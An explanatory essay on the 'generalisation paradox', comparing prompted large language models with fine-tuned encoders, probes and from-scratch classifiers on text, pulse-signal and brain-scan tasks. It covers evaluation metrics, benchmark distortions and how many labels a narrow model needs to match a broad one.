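# The generalisation paradox: why broad models can lose to narrow classifiers trained on less data

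## Broad and narrow classifiers, and what the paradox says

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or news articles into topics. Developers can now get one in two ways. They can take a broad model, or generalist, which learned from wide-ranging data and serves many tasks, and describe the sorting job to it in words. Or they can make a narrow model, or specialist, whose last stage of training used inputs labelled with the correct category for that one job or a few closely related ones. The generalisation paradox is that the narrow model often does the job better, although it is usually far smaller and its labelled set may hold only a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

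Suppose a company runs a chatbot and wants to sort incoming messages by whether they ask for help with a crime. Single words aren't enough to decide this, because "How can I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a computer program, shares most of its words with "How can I kill a person?". The boundary isn't obvious even to a person, who would have to decide whether a question about how burglars pick locks counts as asking for help. Most classifiers for such a task give each message a score, which is higher the more the message looks like a request for help with a crime, and the company flags messages that score above a threshold it chooses.

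### Four ways to build the classifier

The quickest method is prompting, also known as zero-shot classification. The developer writes an instruction, adds the message, and sends both to a large language model (LLM), a model trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines a prompted classifier as a pair of a prompt and a language model. To get a score from a text answer, Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tell the model to answer 1 or 0 and use the probability it assigns to each. If 1 gets a probability of 0.6 and 0 gets 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

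The instruction can be detailed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used one at the AI company Anthropic to find requests about biological weapons. It includes a warning that "cake recipe" may be code for anthrax and a request not to be overzealous, but no labelled examples. Adding labelled examples to the prompt is called in-context learning, or few-shot classification, and doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

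Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The developer usually starts with an encoder such as BERT, a fairly small language model that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers. The developer adds an output layer that converts the vector into one score per category, runs labelled messages through the model in small batches, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct categories get higher probabilities. This does not take long. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in two passes over the training data on a single graphics processor. The labels need not come from people. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), which tests whether small encoders can detect harmful chatbot answers, used training labels decided by a majority vote among LLM judges.

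A probe uses the large model's internal activations to classify a message, without changing the model. While an LLM processes a message, each of its layers computes a vector of activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, took this vector at one layer and averaged it over the message's last eight tokens (word fragments), which gave a list *x* of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model. The probe learns a list of weights *w*, one for each number, and an offset *b*. Its score is *w·x + b*, which means multiplying each number by its weight, adding up the results and then adding the offset. Scores above zero mean "unsafe". Tsatsos fitted such probes on at most 450 labelled prompts. If the LLM is the chatbot itself, it already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

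Finally, a developer can train a classifier from scratch, without a pretrained model. A common method represents each message by its word counts, with more weight on words that are rare across the collection (TF-IDF, for term frequency and inverse document frequency). It then fits the same kind of weighted sum as in a probe. Such a classifier learns only from the labelled set, so if "Python" never occurs there, the word gets no weight.

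Prompting uses a broad model without further training. Fine-tuned encoders, probes and classifiers trained from scratch are narrow, though a probe is an unusual case because it is a tiny classifier that cannot run without a broad model.

### Measuring a classifier on a table of counts

Comparing these classifiers takes a few standard measures. Suppose the company tests one of them on 1,000 messages whose correct labels it knows, and groups the scores into three bands (the counts are invented):

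| Correct label | High score | Middle score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for help with a crime | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Does not | 38 | 190 | 722 | 950 |

If the company flags only the high scores, it catches 40 of the 50 criminal requests, a detection rate (or recall) of 80%. It also flags 38 of the 950 innocent messages, a false positive rate of 4%. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are criminal requests, is 40 out of 78, or 51%. Flagging the middle band as well would raise the detection rate to 96% and the false positive rate to 24%. Every classifier that produces scores has this trade-off, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

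Unlike the detection rate and the false positive rate, precision depends on how common criminal requests are. With the same rates of 80% and 4%, precision drops to about 2% if one message in a thousand is criminal instead of one in twenty. On a test set that is half criminal, it would be 95%. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) balanced their test sets, half positive and half negative, as researchers often do. A precision figure from such a test would not apply to ordinary traffic.

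Accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is 95.2% here, but a program that never flags anything would reach 95%. Macro-F1 shows a larger difference between the classifier and that program. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is low whenever either is low. It is 0.625 for the criminal class and 0.974 for the innocent class, where precision is 912 out of 922 and recall is 912 out of 950. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, 0.80, so the 50 criminal messages count for as much as the 950 innocent ones. The program that never flags anything gets 0.49.

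AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random criminal message scores higher than a random innocent one, with ties counting as half. The table has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one criminal and one innocent message. Each of the 40 high-scoring criminal messages beats the 912 innocent ones in the lower bands and ties with 38. Each of the 8 in the middle beats 722 and ties with 190, and each of the 2 at the bottom beats none and ties with 722. The total is 44,498 wins, for an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

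A classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 may still be useless to a company that can tolerate a false positive rate of only 1%, because AUROC also averages over false positive rates that nobody would accept in practice. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had about the same AUROC as mid-sized LLMs. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 43% of the dangerous cases, while the best LLM detected 55%. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues compute the area under the curve on a logarithmic scale and only between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%.

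### The pattern, and why it looks paradoxical

The results in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) are typical. Fine-tuned encoders of the BERT family beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at sorting news and encyclopedia entries by topic, matched them on the sentiment of short phrases, and lost to them on the sentiment of film reviews. The labelled sets had 25,000 to 560,000 examples, but far fewer are often enough. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, found that small specialised models needed about 100 labels on average to match large general ones. This is a tendency with clear exceptions. When Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026), in *NEPSEE*, sorted Nepali sentences into negative, neutral and positive, three commercial LLMs did as well as the best fine-tuned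 encoders without any labels, and on a five-point scale Claude Opus 5.5 beat every encoder. Opus 5.5 is much newer than GPT-4o, which may be part of the reason.

The paradox is surprising mostly because breadth has served AI so well. A large language model is trained on text that covers criminal law, slang, chemistry and computer programming, so one would expect it to tell a question about Python from a murder plan without further training. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) sets out two general arguments for learning from everything at once before arguing for specialisation. One is the record of scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its size, data and computing budget grow.

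The other is a theorem, Stein's paradox, which concerns estimating three or more unrelated quantities from noisy data on each. The natural method is to estimate each quantity from its own data, but some method that pools the data does better. Its expected squared error, summed over the quantities, is never higher, whatever the true values are, and is sometimes lower. As an argument against specialising, this has three gaps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the theorem ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from, when someone may have tampered with them. The third gap probably matters more for classification. The guarantee covers only the sum of the errors, so the pooled estimate of any single quantity can be worse, and the company with the chatbot cares about only one task.

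"Generalisation paradox" is a convenient label for broad models losing to narrow classifiers, but no paper appears to define the phrase in this sense. In recent work, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) use it for a different puzzle, which is why models with enough parameters to memorise their training data still do well on new data. Solving that puzzle would not explain why a small model sometimes beats a large one.

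### Three meanings of "less data"

The claim that the narrow model wins "on less data" is ambiguous, and much of the apparent paradox comes from switching between its meanings.

"Less data" could mean less data in total, counting everything used to train the model. Strictly, only classifiers trained from scratch learn from examples of the task alone, and they sometimes do as well as broad models. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024) compares such classifiers and forecasters with foundation models in genomics, satellite imaging and time series. Foundation models are large models that developers first pretrain on a wide range of data from a field and then fine-tune. They had not overtaken the models that used only data from the target task. This is the clearest form of the paradox, because the extra data gave almost no benefit.

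In language tasks, the extra data usually does help. Baral and colleagues trained a word-count classifier from scratch on 2,235 labelled Nepali sentences and reached a macro-F1 of 0.766. NepBERTa, an encoder pretrained on about 0.8 billion words of Nepali news, reached 0.877 after fine-tuning on the same sentences, and 0.833 after fine-tuning on a tenth of them. Tsatsos offers a cleaner comparison, because the classifiers are of the same type, were trained on the same prompts and differ only in their input. On prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share their alarming words, the best classifier using only the text had an AUROC of 0.728, while probes using an LLM's activations had 0.878 to 0.931. The LLM's broad training accounts for the difference, which was smaller on prompts from another source (only 0.03 in one case). So most narrow models in use are first pretrained on broad data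 and then trained on a small labelled set. Their pretraining data may be much smaller than a commercial LLM's, but it is still far larger than any labelled set.

If "data" means examples of the target task, the narrow model has more of it than the broad one. Gupta compared classifiers that sort requests to a company's computer helpdesk into eight categories. DistilBERT learned from 33,486 labelled requests and sorted 88% of the test requests correctly. The prompted LLMs, all of them small or cheap models, got the names of the categories and at most 24 examples, and the best of them sorted 48% correctly. Gupta warns against reading this as a pure comparison of capability, and I think the warning is right, because the categories had names like "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project" and came without definitions. A model can be trained on a vast amount of text without learning how this particular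 company separates its categories. It can be hard to establish whether a broad model really has no labels for a task, though. Pecher and colleagues found LLMs much more competitive on public datasets that had formed part of their training.

The remaining possibility is that the narrow classifier had less data in the last stage of training. For a chatbot, that stage covers all sorts of requests, and classification of any kind may be a small part of it. In one experiment, Martin and Roger trained a model on 3,000 classification examples and 200,000 general instructions. Each classification example gave the model only one token to learn from, so it learned from 3,000 classification tokens and about 800 million tokens from general instructions. A narrow model's last stage uses far less data, but all of it is relevant to the task.

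These quantities can rank the same two models differently. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compares a pretrained encoder, fine-tuned on 2,818 examples from a mixture of tasks, with word-count classifiers trained from scratch, one for each of six tasks. The word-count classifiers were right 89.9% of the time and the encoder 84.2%. The encoder had more data in total, but the result is weak evidence that a model can win with less data, because the encoder's mixture included 399 examples of the multilingual task, where the word-count classifier had 1,707, and none of the human-resources task, where the word-count classifier had 443.

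It also shows that breadth is a matter of degree. An encoder tuned on a mixture of tasks is narrower than a chatbot but broader than a classifier for one of those tasks. Guard models, which flag harmful requests to an AI system or harmful answers from it, often fall between the two as well. Llama Guard, an early one, was trained to detect several kinds of harm at once, each with its own written criterion, and could then apply criteria it had not been trained on.

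## How large the gap is in text, images and medicine

The measured gap in macro-F1 ranges from a lead of about 0.7 for the narrow model to a lead of 0.1 for the broad one. Much of this range comes from which broad models researchers chose, what instructions they wrote and who labelled the test data, so a score means little without those details.

### The gap in 2024

Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, fine-tuned five small language models on roughly 1,200 to 7,800 labelled texts per task and compared them with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which got only a written instruction. The best small model scored highest on all four tasks, but by very different margins. On the tone of New York Times coverage of the US economy, it reached a macro-F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for GPT-4. On whether tweets supported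 Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, the best small model scored 0.93 and the best prompted LLM 0.57. The corresponding scores were 0.82 and 0.26 on nationalist parties' positions towards the European Union, and 0.85 and 0.18 on anger in German political texts.

Bucher and Martini tested the fine-tuned models on only 200 texts per task. With that sample size, an accuracy of 92% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Sampling error could therefore account for most of the five-point lead in accuracy on the newspaper task, but not for the other three leads.

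*Language Models for Text Classification* (Edwards and Camacho-Collados, 2024) covers a wider range of text, with 16 datasets that include news topics, hateful tweets, medical abstracts and EU legislation. The training sets had between 517 and about 144,000 examples. RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 354 million parameters, averaged a macro-F1 of 0.657 after fine-tuning. Flan-T5, a larger model that Google had tuned to follow instructions, averaged 0.378 when prompted without examples and 0.416 with one example per category. LLaMA 2, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 0.263 and 0.288 under the same two conditions. Edwards and Camacho-Collados tested GPT-3.5 on only some of the datasets, where it usually did much better than the other prompted models. At detecting irony in tweets, it scored 0.727, compared with 0.688 for the best fine-tuned model.

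The encoder's lead depended on its labels. When RoBERTa-large also got just one example per category, its average fell to 0.278, well below Flan-T5's.

### Newer broad models on text

Valdes Gonzalez's mixed results show that broad models had caught up on some tasks by 2026. The table gives the macro-F1 of the best of three fine-tuned encoders and of each LLM. Each LLM was prompted with and without labelled examples, and the table gives the better result.

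| Dataset | Training texts | Best encoder | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 25,000 | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| SST-2 (short phrases, positive or negative) | 47,144 | 0.944 | 0.905 | 0.944 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 120,000 | 0.946 | 0.897 | 0.914 |
| DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia entry) | 560,000 | 0.994 | 0.971 | 0.988 |

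Each score varied by at most 0.003 between repeated runs. The test sets had 3,800 to 12,500 texts, so the sampling error of each score is below ±0.01. Claude and the best encoder therefore tied on SST-2, while the differences on the other datasets are probably real. Small differences between high scores can also mean large relative differences in the number of mistakes. On DBPedia the best encoder made about half as many mistakes as Claude (0.6% of texts against 1.2%), and on IMDB Claude made about a third fewer than the best encoder.

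Putting labelled examples in the prompt had no consistent effect. It raised Claude's score on SST-2 from 0.918 to 0.944 but lowered it on AG News from 0.914 to 0.906. Sorting a million news articles cost $6 to $10 with an encoder and $276 to $1,272 with an LLM.

The most recent comparison, a Nepali sentiment test that Baral and colleagues ran in October 2026, is less favourable to narrow models. The LLMs received the same instructions as the human annotators. On three categories, Claude Opus 5.5 had a macro-F1 of 0.896, against 0.877 for NepBERTa, the best encoder. The test used 479 sentences, too few to show which model is better. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.015 to 0.051.

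With five categories, from strongly negative to strongly positive, Claude reached a macro-F1 of 0.838 and the best encoder, IndicBERTv2, reached 0.734. The confidence interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.186, barely excludes zero. Claude's accuracy was 86%, the same as NepBERTa's, and its lead in macro-F1 comes from the rare categories. The training set had only 14 sentences that both annotators called strongly negative and 43 that both called strongly positive, and no encoder averaged an F1 above 0.22 on the strongly negative category. Raising F1 by 0.5 on one of the five categories adds 0.1 to macro-F1, about the size of Claude's lead. The test set had only seven sentences that both annotators called strongly negative, so much of the result depended on a few sentences. The difference would matter little for measuring the general mood of Nepali politics, but it might matter for finding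 the most hostile tweets.

Not every LLM did this well. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the best encoders on three categories but scored 0.705 on five, below both NepBERTa and IndicBERTv2. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight LLM, scored 0.790 on three categories, barely better than the word-count classifier that Baral and colleagues trained from scratch.

The gap was much larger on regulatory text, which is sorted into far more categories. Edwards and Camacho-Collados had already found that fine-tuning's lead was about twice as large on tasks with several categories as on yes-or-no tasks. *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates* (Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop, 2025) used a taxonomy that divides anti-money-laundering rules into 164 kinds of obligation. Its main metric is weighted F1, an average over categories in which common categories count for more. A specialised model from the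 company RegGenome beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six commercial LLMs, by 16 percentage points, a relative gain of 38%, which implies scores of about 58% and 42%. On cryptocurrency rules, which have 190 detailed categories, the lead was 21 points, or 72%, which implies scores of about 50% and 29%.

The authors have a stake in this result. Ashton-Lelliott is a senior data scientist at RegGenome, which supplied the taxonomies for the test. Wardrop, a professor at Cambridge Judge Business School, founded the Regulatory Genome Project, in which RegGenome is the private partner. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's article *Study* (2025), nearly 100 regulators and commercial customers use RegGenome's data, and the model succeeded because of its high-quality, proprietary training data. Outsiders would need that training data to check the result. A large gap is still plausible with so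 many categories, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

The winning model is also small only compared with the commercial LLMs. It was built from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as RoBERTa-large. Its lead probably depends more on labelled examples from the taxonomy in question than on general knowledge of regulation. A more general RegGenome model, meant for new taxonomies, scored only 0.38 on taxonomies it had no training examples for. That is no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on money laundering, although the comparison is loose because the taxonomies differ.

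Specialisation can help even when models get no labelled examples of the task. In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) tested 38 models this way on 22 English datasets, and the best was Qwen3-Reranker-8B. Search engines use rerankers to score how relevant a document is to a query. Aarab treated the text as the query and the category names as the documents. The reranker reached an average macro-F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best general LLM with 4 to 12 billion parameters. A reranker can handle any subject, so it is less narrow than a spam filter, but it does only one kind of job. The result may not apply to commercial LLMs, which are usually much larger than 12 billion parameters.

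### Pulse signals and brain scans

Two recent medical comparisons use a different design, in which every model is fine-tuned on the target task and what it learned beforehand varies. Because every model ends up narrow, these comparisons test broad pretraining and can't show how a prompted model would have done.

*Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (Kataria, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares three groups of models on photoplethysmography (PPG), the optical pulse measurement used in smartwatches and hospital finger clips. The generalists were trained on all kinds of time series, such as weather, traffic and electricity use. The specialists were trained only on PPG signals, and the third group were traditional machine-learning methods trained from scratch on each task. Across 23 evaluations, the specialists performed best in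 10, the generalists in 7.5 and the traditional methods in 5.5, with ties split. Many of the evaluations involved predicting a number, such as heart rate. The table shows four that involved predicting a category.

| Task and dataset | Best generalist | Best PPG specialist | Best traditional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, Stanford (F1, %) | 87.8 ± 0.9 | 93.9 ± 0.4 | 86.5 ± 0.9 |
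| Atrial fibrillation, Simband (F1, %) | 69.7 ± 3.8 | 67.9 ± 3.8 | 68.2 ± 3.6 |
| Mental workload, MAUS (F1, %) | 68.5 ± 2.0 | 72.8 ± 2.1 | 67.2 ± 2.3 |
| Physical activity, Pulse Transit (accuracy, %) | 88.0 ± 1.1 | 87.5 ± 0.9 | 84.2 ± 1.0 |

Only the first row shows a specialist clearly ahead, by six points. On the Simband data, the three groups are within two points of each other, and each score is uncertain by almost four. The traditional method in that row is logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of 37 hand-designed features of the pulse wave. It did about as well as models pretrained on large collections of signals. This matches the result of *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* in other fields.

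The size of the specialists' advantage also depended on how the models were fine-tuned. Kataria and colleagues compared four model families more closely. When they kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only a small output layer, both PPG-specialist families beat both generalist families at detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the gap between the best and worst family shrank on five of six classification tasks. One generalist, Chronos-2, went from 31% to 88% accuracy at identifying people by their pulse. So a generalist can start with poor features for a task and still do well after full fine-tuning.

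The specialists' training helped most when the pulse wave directly reflects the quantity being predicted. With the pretrained weights fixed, a specialist was best on 8 of 11 evaluations of heart rate, breathing rate or blood oxygen, but on only about a quarter of those of blood chemistry. Model size was a poor guide to performance, as the largest version of a model was best in about a third of cases, the rate expected from choosing among three sizes at random.

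Pretraining had a clearer advantage on brain scans. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) describes FOMO25, a competition in which teams pretrained models on unlabelled scans and then fine-tuned them on very few labelled ones. In the main track, teams pretrained on 60,529 scans from 16 public sources. One task was to detect infarcts, areas of tissue that have died from a lack of blood. The teams had 21 labelled cases for this task from hospitals in India, 13 with an infarct and 8 without. The test set had 320 scans from Danish hospitals, half of them with an infarct.

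The best model reached an AUROC of 0.789. A network that the organisers trained from scratch on the same 21 cases reached about 0.58, not much better than guessing. Another, which had 80 labelled scans from Denmark to learn from, reached about 0.68. With 160 test scans of each kind, an AUROC near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the best model's lead over the first network is much larger than chance would explain.

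The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of pretraining, because it sets the best of many entries against a single baseline. The ten entries in the main track ranged from 0.440, which is worse than guessing, to 0.789. Their median was 0.686, about the same as the network trained on the Danish scans and well above the one trained on the same 21 cases. Using a typical pretrained model therefore helped about as much as training on 80 local scans instead of 21 foreign ones.

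More pretraining data did not clearly help. In a second track, teams could use any data, and one used more than a million scans. The best infarct score in that track was 0.671, lower than in the main track. Different teams made different choices in the two tracks, so this is weak evidence about data size, but it does not support the idea that broader pretraining is always better. The winner on infarcts came ninth of ten overall because it outlined tumours very poorly.

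FOMO25 and the PPG benchmark probably produced different results for training from scratch because they had different numbers of labels. A network can't learn much about infarcts from 21 cases, so almost any knowledge of what brains look like helps. Munk and colleagues note that training on labelled data alone remains highly competitive with a large labelled set, and that their competition did not test that situation.

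### What distorts the comparisons

IMDB and AG News appear in the text comparisons by Edwards and Camacho-Collados, by Valdes Gonzalez and by Aarab. Both datasets have been public for more than a decade, so a broad model may already have trained on them, which researchers call contamination. If its training data included the test texts with their labels, it may have memorised the answers. If the data included only the training texts with their labels, the model can't have memorised the test answers this way, but it has still trained on labelled examples of the task. The test then compares two models that both trained on the task, one of them among many other things.

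Edwards and Camacho-Collados knew that Flan-T5 had been trained on IMDB and AG News, so they could look for this effect. Prompted without examples, Flan-T5 trailed the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large by 0.007 in macro-F1 on IMDB and 0.095 on AG News, but by an average of 0.28 on the other datasets. Contamination may not explain all of this difference, since judging whether a film review is positive is easier than most of the other tasks. The gap was also fairly small, at 0.12, on BBC news topics, which they do not list among Flan-T5's training data.

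Nobody outside the companies can run the same check on most commercial LLMs, because their training data are secret. Aarab left out models whose documentation lists the test datasets as training material, but warns that undocumented overlap may remain. Contamination mainly helps the broad model, so it casts some doubt on the wins of GPT-4o and Claude on IMDB, but not on the encoders' wins on AG News and DBPedia, which might have been larger without it. The Nepali test is less likely to be contaminated, because some of its tweets date from August 2026, Baral and colleagues collected the LLMs' answers at the start of October, and no LLM had seen a human label.

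Weak prompts, by contrast, make the broad model look worse than it is. The prompts Bucher and Martini published explain part of their largest gaps. The prompt for the tweets never mentions Kavanaugh. It asks for the stance "towards the given text" and offers a positive and a negative stance without naming a target. A tweet that angrily attacks Kavanaugh's opponents supports the nomination, but a model given this prompt could reasonably label it negative. The fine-tuned models didn't need the target named in a prompt, because they learned what the labels meant from about 1,200 labelled tweets.

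In the party-position task, the prompt and the labels measured different things. Human coders recorded how strongly a party opposed European integration, and they counted a demand to reform EU policy as moderate opposition. The prompt was instead about how strongly the text supported leaving the EU. A party that wants reform but doesn't want to leave is "neutral towards Leave demands" in the prompt's terms, so a model that answered the prompt correctly would be marked wrong. Moderate opposition made up 83% of the texts, so this mismatch could have produced most of the gap. In the newspaper task, which had a clear prompt and two obvious labels, the gap in macro-F1 was only 0.06.

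The result on anger is stranger, because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were right about only 15% to 20% of the texts, although there were just two possible answers. About 29% of the texts were angry, so blind guessing would be right at least 29% of the time, whatever the mix of answers. To do much worse than that, a model has to recognise anger fairly well and give the opposite answer. Reversing GPT-3.5's answers would make them right 85% of the time, compared with 87% to 89% for the fine-tuned models. Bucher and Martini read the low scores as a sign that prompting fails on specialised tasks. It seems more likely that someone swapped the two labels when scoring the answers, especially as BART, which they prompted quite differently, also scored below 29%.

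The wording of even a reasonable prompt can lower a model's score. Edwards and Camacho-Collados tried three phrasings, and Flan-T5's average macro-F1 without examples ranged from 0.302 to 0.459, with the most generic phrasing scoring highest. One example per category nearly removed the difference. Some models also failed to follow the instruction. Without examples, LLaMA 1 gave an answer outside the list of categories 47% of the time.

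The choice of broad model can matter even more than the prompt. On the Reuters news dataset, where the fine-tuned RoBERTa-large had a macro-F1 of 0.869, LLaMA 2 scored 0.168, Flan-T5 0.334 and GPT-3.5 0.718, so the gap ranged from 0.15 to 0.70 depending on the model. Recent papers can also use older models. Valdes Gonzalez published in 2026 but used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and had both LLMs answer without first reasoning in writing. Among these text comparisons, only that of Baral and colleagues includes LLMs that were current in autumn 2026, and it is also the one in which the broad models did best. Its task was different too, so it is unclear how much of the older gaps would remain if the tests were rerun with current models.

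Researchers can also handicap the narrow model by accident. Baral and colleagues found that NepBERTa's default tokenizer, the program that cuts a text into tokens, deletes many of the vowel signs in Nepali script. With this setting, NepBERTa's macro-F1 on three categories was 0.793 instead of 0.877. If they had not noticed, they would have reported that Claude, the broad model, was ahead by 0.10 instead of tied with NepBERTa.

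When researchers test several narrow models, they often report the one that did best on the test set, but a user has to choose a model before seeing the test results. On the five-category task, a user who followed the usual method of choosing on a separate development set would have picked an encoder that scored 0.618 on the test. Claude would have beaten that encoder by 0.22, twice its lead over the best encoder. The development set was a poor guide to performance on the strongly negative category because it had only one sentence that both annotators had placed there.

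Finally, labels reflect the habits of the people who made them. The two annotators of the Nepali sentences had the same instructions as the LLMs, but one called 30% of the sentences neutral and the other 45%. Of the sentences that the first called positive, the second called 47% neutral. With three categories to choose from, they agreed on only 65.5% of the sentences. If the second annotator's labels had been the answer key, the first annotator, a careful human reader, would have scored 65.5%. An encoder fine-tuned on the second annotator's labels could have learned how that person separates the categories and scored higher, without understanding the sentences any better.

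Baral and colleagues avoided this by keeping only sentences whose tone both annotators labelled the same way, as positive, neutral or negative, and dropping the other 1,704. This removed an unfair advantage for the encoders, but it also removed the borderline cases, where labelled examples would probably have helped the encoders most. That may partly explain the tie on three categories.

Whether learning such habits is a flaw depends on what the classifier is for. A researcher who wants to know how Nepali politicians feel has no reason to prefer one annotator's idea of neutral, but a company that sorts helpdesk requests into its own categories, as in Gupta's test, wants the classifier to interpret each request as the company would.

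## How many labelled examples a narrow model needs

The number of labelled examples a narrow model needs to match a broad one depends as much on the broad model as on the narrow one. A prompted broad model's error rate stays the same however many labels a developer collects, because it isn't trained on them. A narrow model's error rate falls as its labelled set grows, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a limit. If that limit is below the broad model's error rate, the break-even point is the number of labels at which the two error rates are equal.

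### A flat line and a falling curve

Suppose a narrow model trained on *n* labels has an error rate of 0.05 + 1.5/√*n*. The error approaches 0.05 as *n* grows, and the second term is the extra error from having only *n* labels. The error is 0.20 with 100 labels, 0.10 with 900 and 0.065 with 10,000. The narrow model matches a broad model with error *E* when *n* = (1.5 / (*E* − 0.05))².

| Broad model's error | Distance above the narrow model's limit | Break-even point |
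|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.07 | about 460 labels |
| 0.08 | 0.03 | 2,500 labels |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 22,500 labels |
| 0.05 or less | none | never |

The narrow model needs four times as many labels to halve its distance from the limit. If the broad model's error falls from 0.12 to 0.08, it makes a third fewer errors, but the break-even point rises more than fivefold. Below 0.05, there is no break-even point. If better pretraining of the narrow model halves the coefficient from 1.5 to 0.75, every break-even point in the table falls to a quarter of its value.

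*Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) fits curves of this shape, with a free exponent in place of the square root, to the errors of classifiers trained on tabular data. It compares each curve with the error of the best LLM setup without further training. In 86% of the combinations of dataset and classifier, the trained classifier overtook the LLM with no more labels than the dataset already had. In 40% it was ahead at the smallest labelled subset, or 48% based on the measured points instead of the fitted curves. The six combinations whose curves never fell below the LLM's error all involved weak or ill-suited classifiers, so the choice of narrow model matters too.

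### What theory says about the crossing

Which of two models is more accurate can also depend on how many labelled examples they both learn from. Ng and Jordan (2001) analysed this in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* for two simple methods, naive Bayes and logistic regression, on tasks with two categories. Naive Bayes is generative, meaning it learns what the inputs in each category look like and uses this to infer the category of a new input. To detect spam, it estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in other mail, then combines these frequencies as if words occurred independently. Logistic regression is discriminative, meaning it learns only how to separate the categories, in this case by choosing a weight for each word. Both methods classify using a weighted sum, so they choose from the same set of possible classifiers and differ only in how they set the weights.

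Logistic regression and naive Bayes choose from the same set of classifiers. With unlimited data, logistic regression converges to the one with the lowest error, at least in the version that Ng and Jordan analysed, which minimises mistakes on the training data. Naive Bayes may converge to a worse one because it treats words as independent when they are not. But naive Bayes may need far fewer examples to get close to the error it would reach with unlimited data. With *d* features, such as words, logistic regression needs on the order of *d* examples, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of log *d*.

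The logarithm arises because naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately, and the chance that any one estimate is far off shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. The kind of inequality used in the proof implies that about 2,260 examples per category are enough for a 95% chance that the estimated frequencies of 1,000 words are all within 0.05 of their true values. For 10,000 words, about 2,720 are enough.

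Accurate frequencies lead to accurate classification only if neither category is very rare, no feature is almost always present or almost always absent within a category, and few inputs lie close to the boundary, where a small error in the estimates would change the answer. The last condition holds, for example, if there are many features, a fixed share of them differ between the categories, and all the features are independent within each category. Text fits these assumptions badly, since most words are absent from almost every message.

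Ng and Jordan also tested both methods on 15 datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. The results largely matched the theory, with naive Bayes ahead when there were few training examples and logistic regression ahead when there were more. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on small datasets that may have had too few examples for it to do so.

A prompted LLM resembles naive Bayes in that it has already reached its limiting error when the narrow model has barely started to learn. The analogy fails when labels are plentiful. Logistic regression is sure to have a lower limiting error than naive Bayes only because both methods draw on the same set of classifiers. A small encoder and an LLM don't, and the encoder may be unable to represent distinctions that the LLM can. The encoder's error may therefore stay above the LLM's, however many labels it is trained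 on.

The pattern does not always hold, even when the data are the same. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, from scratch on nine text datasets. When data were scarce, all the one-layer models performed close to chance, and only the discriminative encoder kept improving as data grew. With 12 layers, two generative designs beat the encoder when data were scarce.

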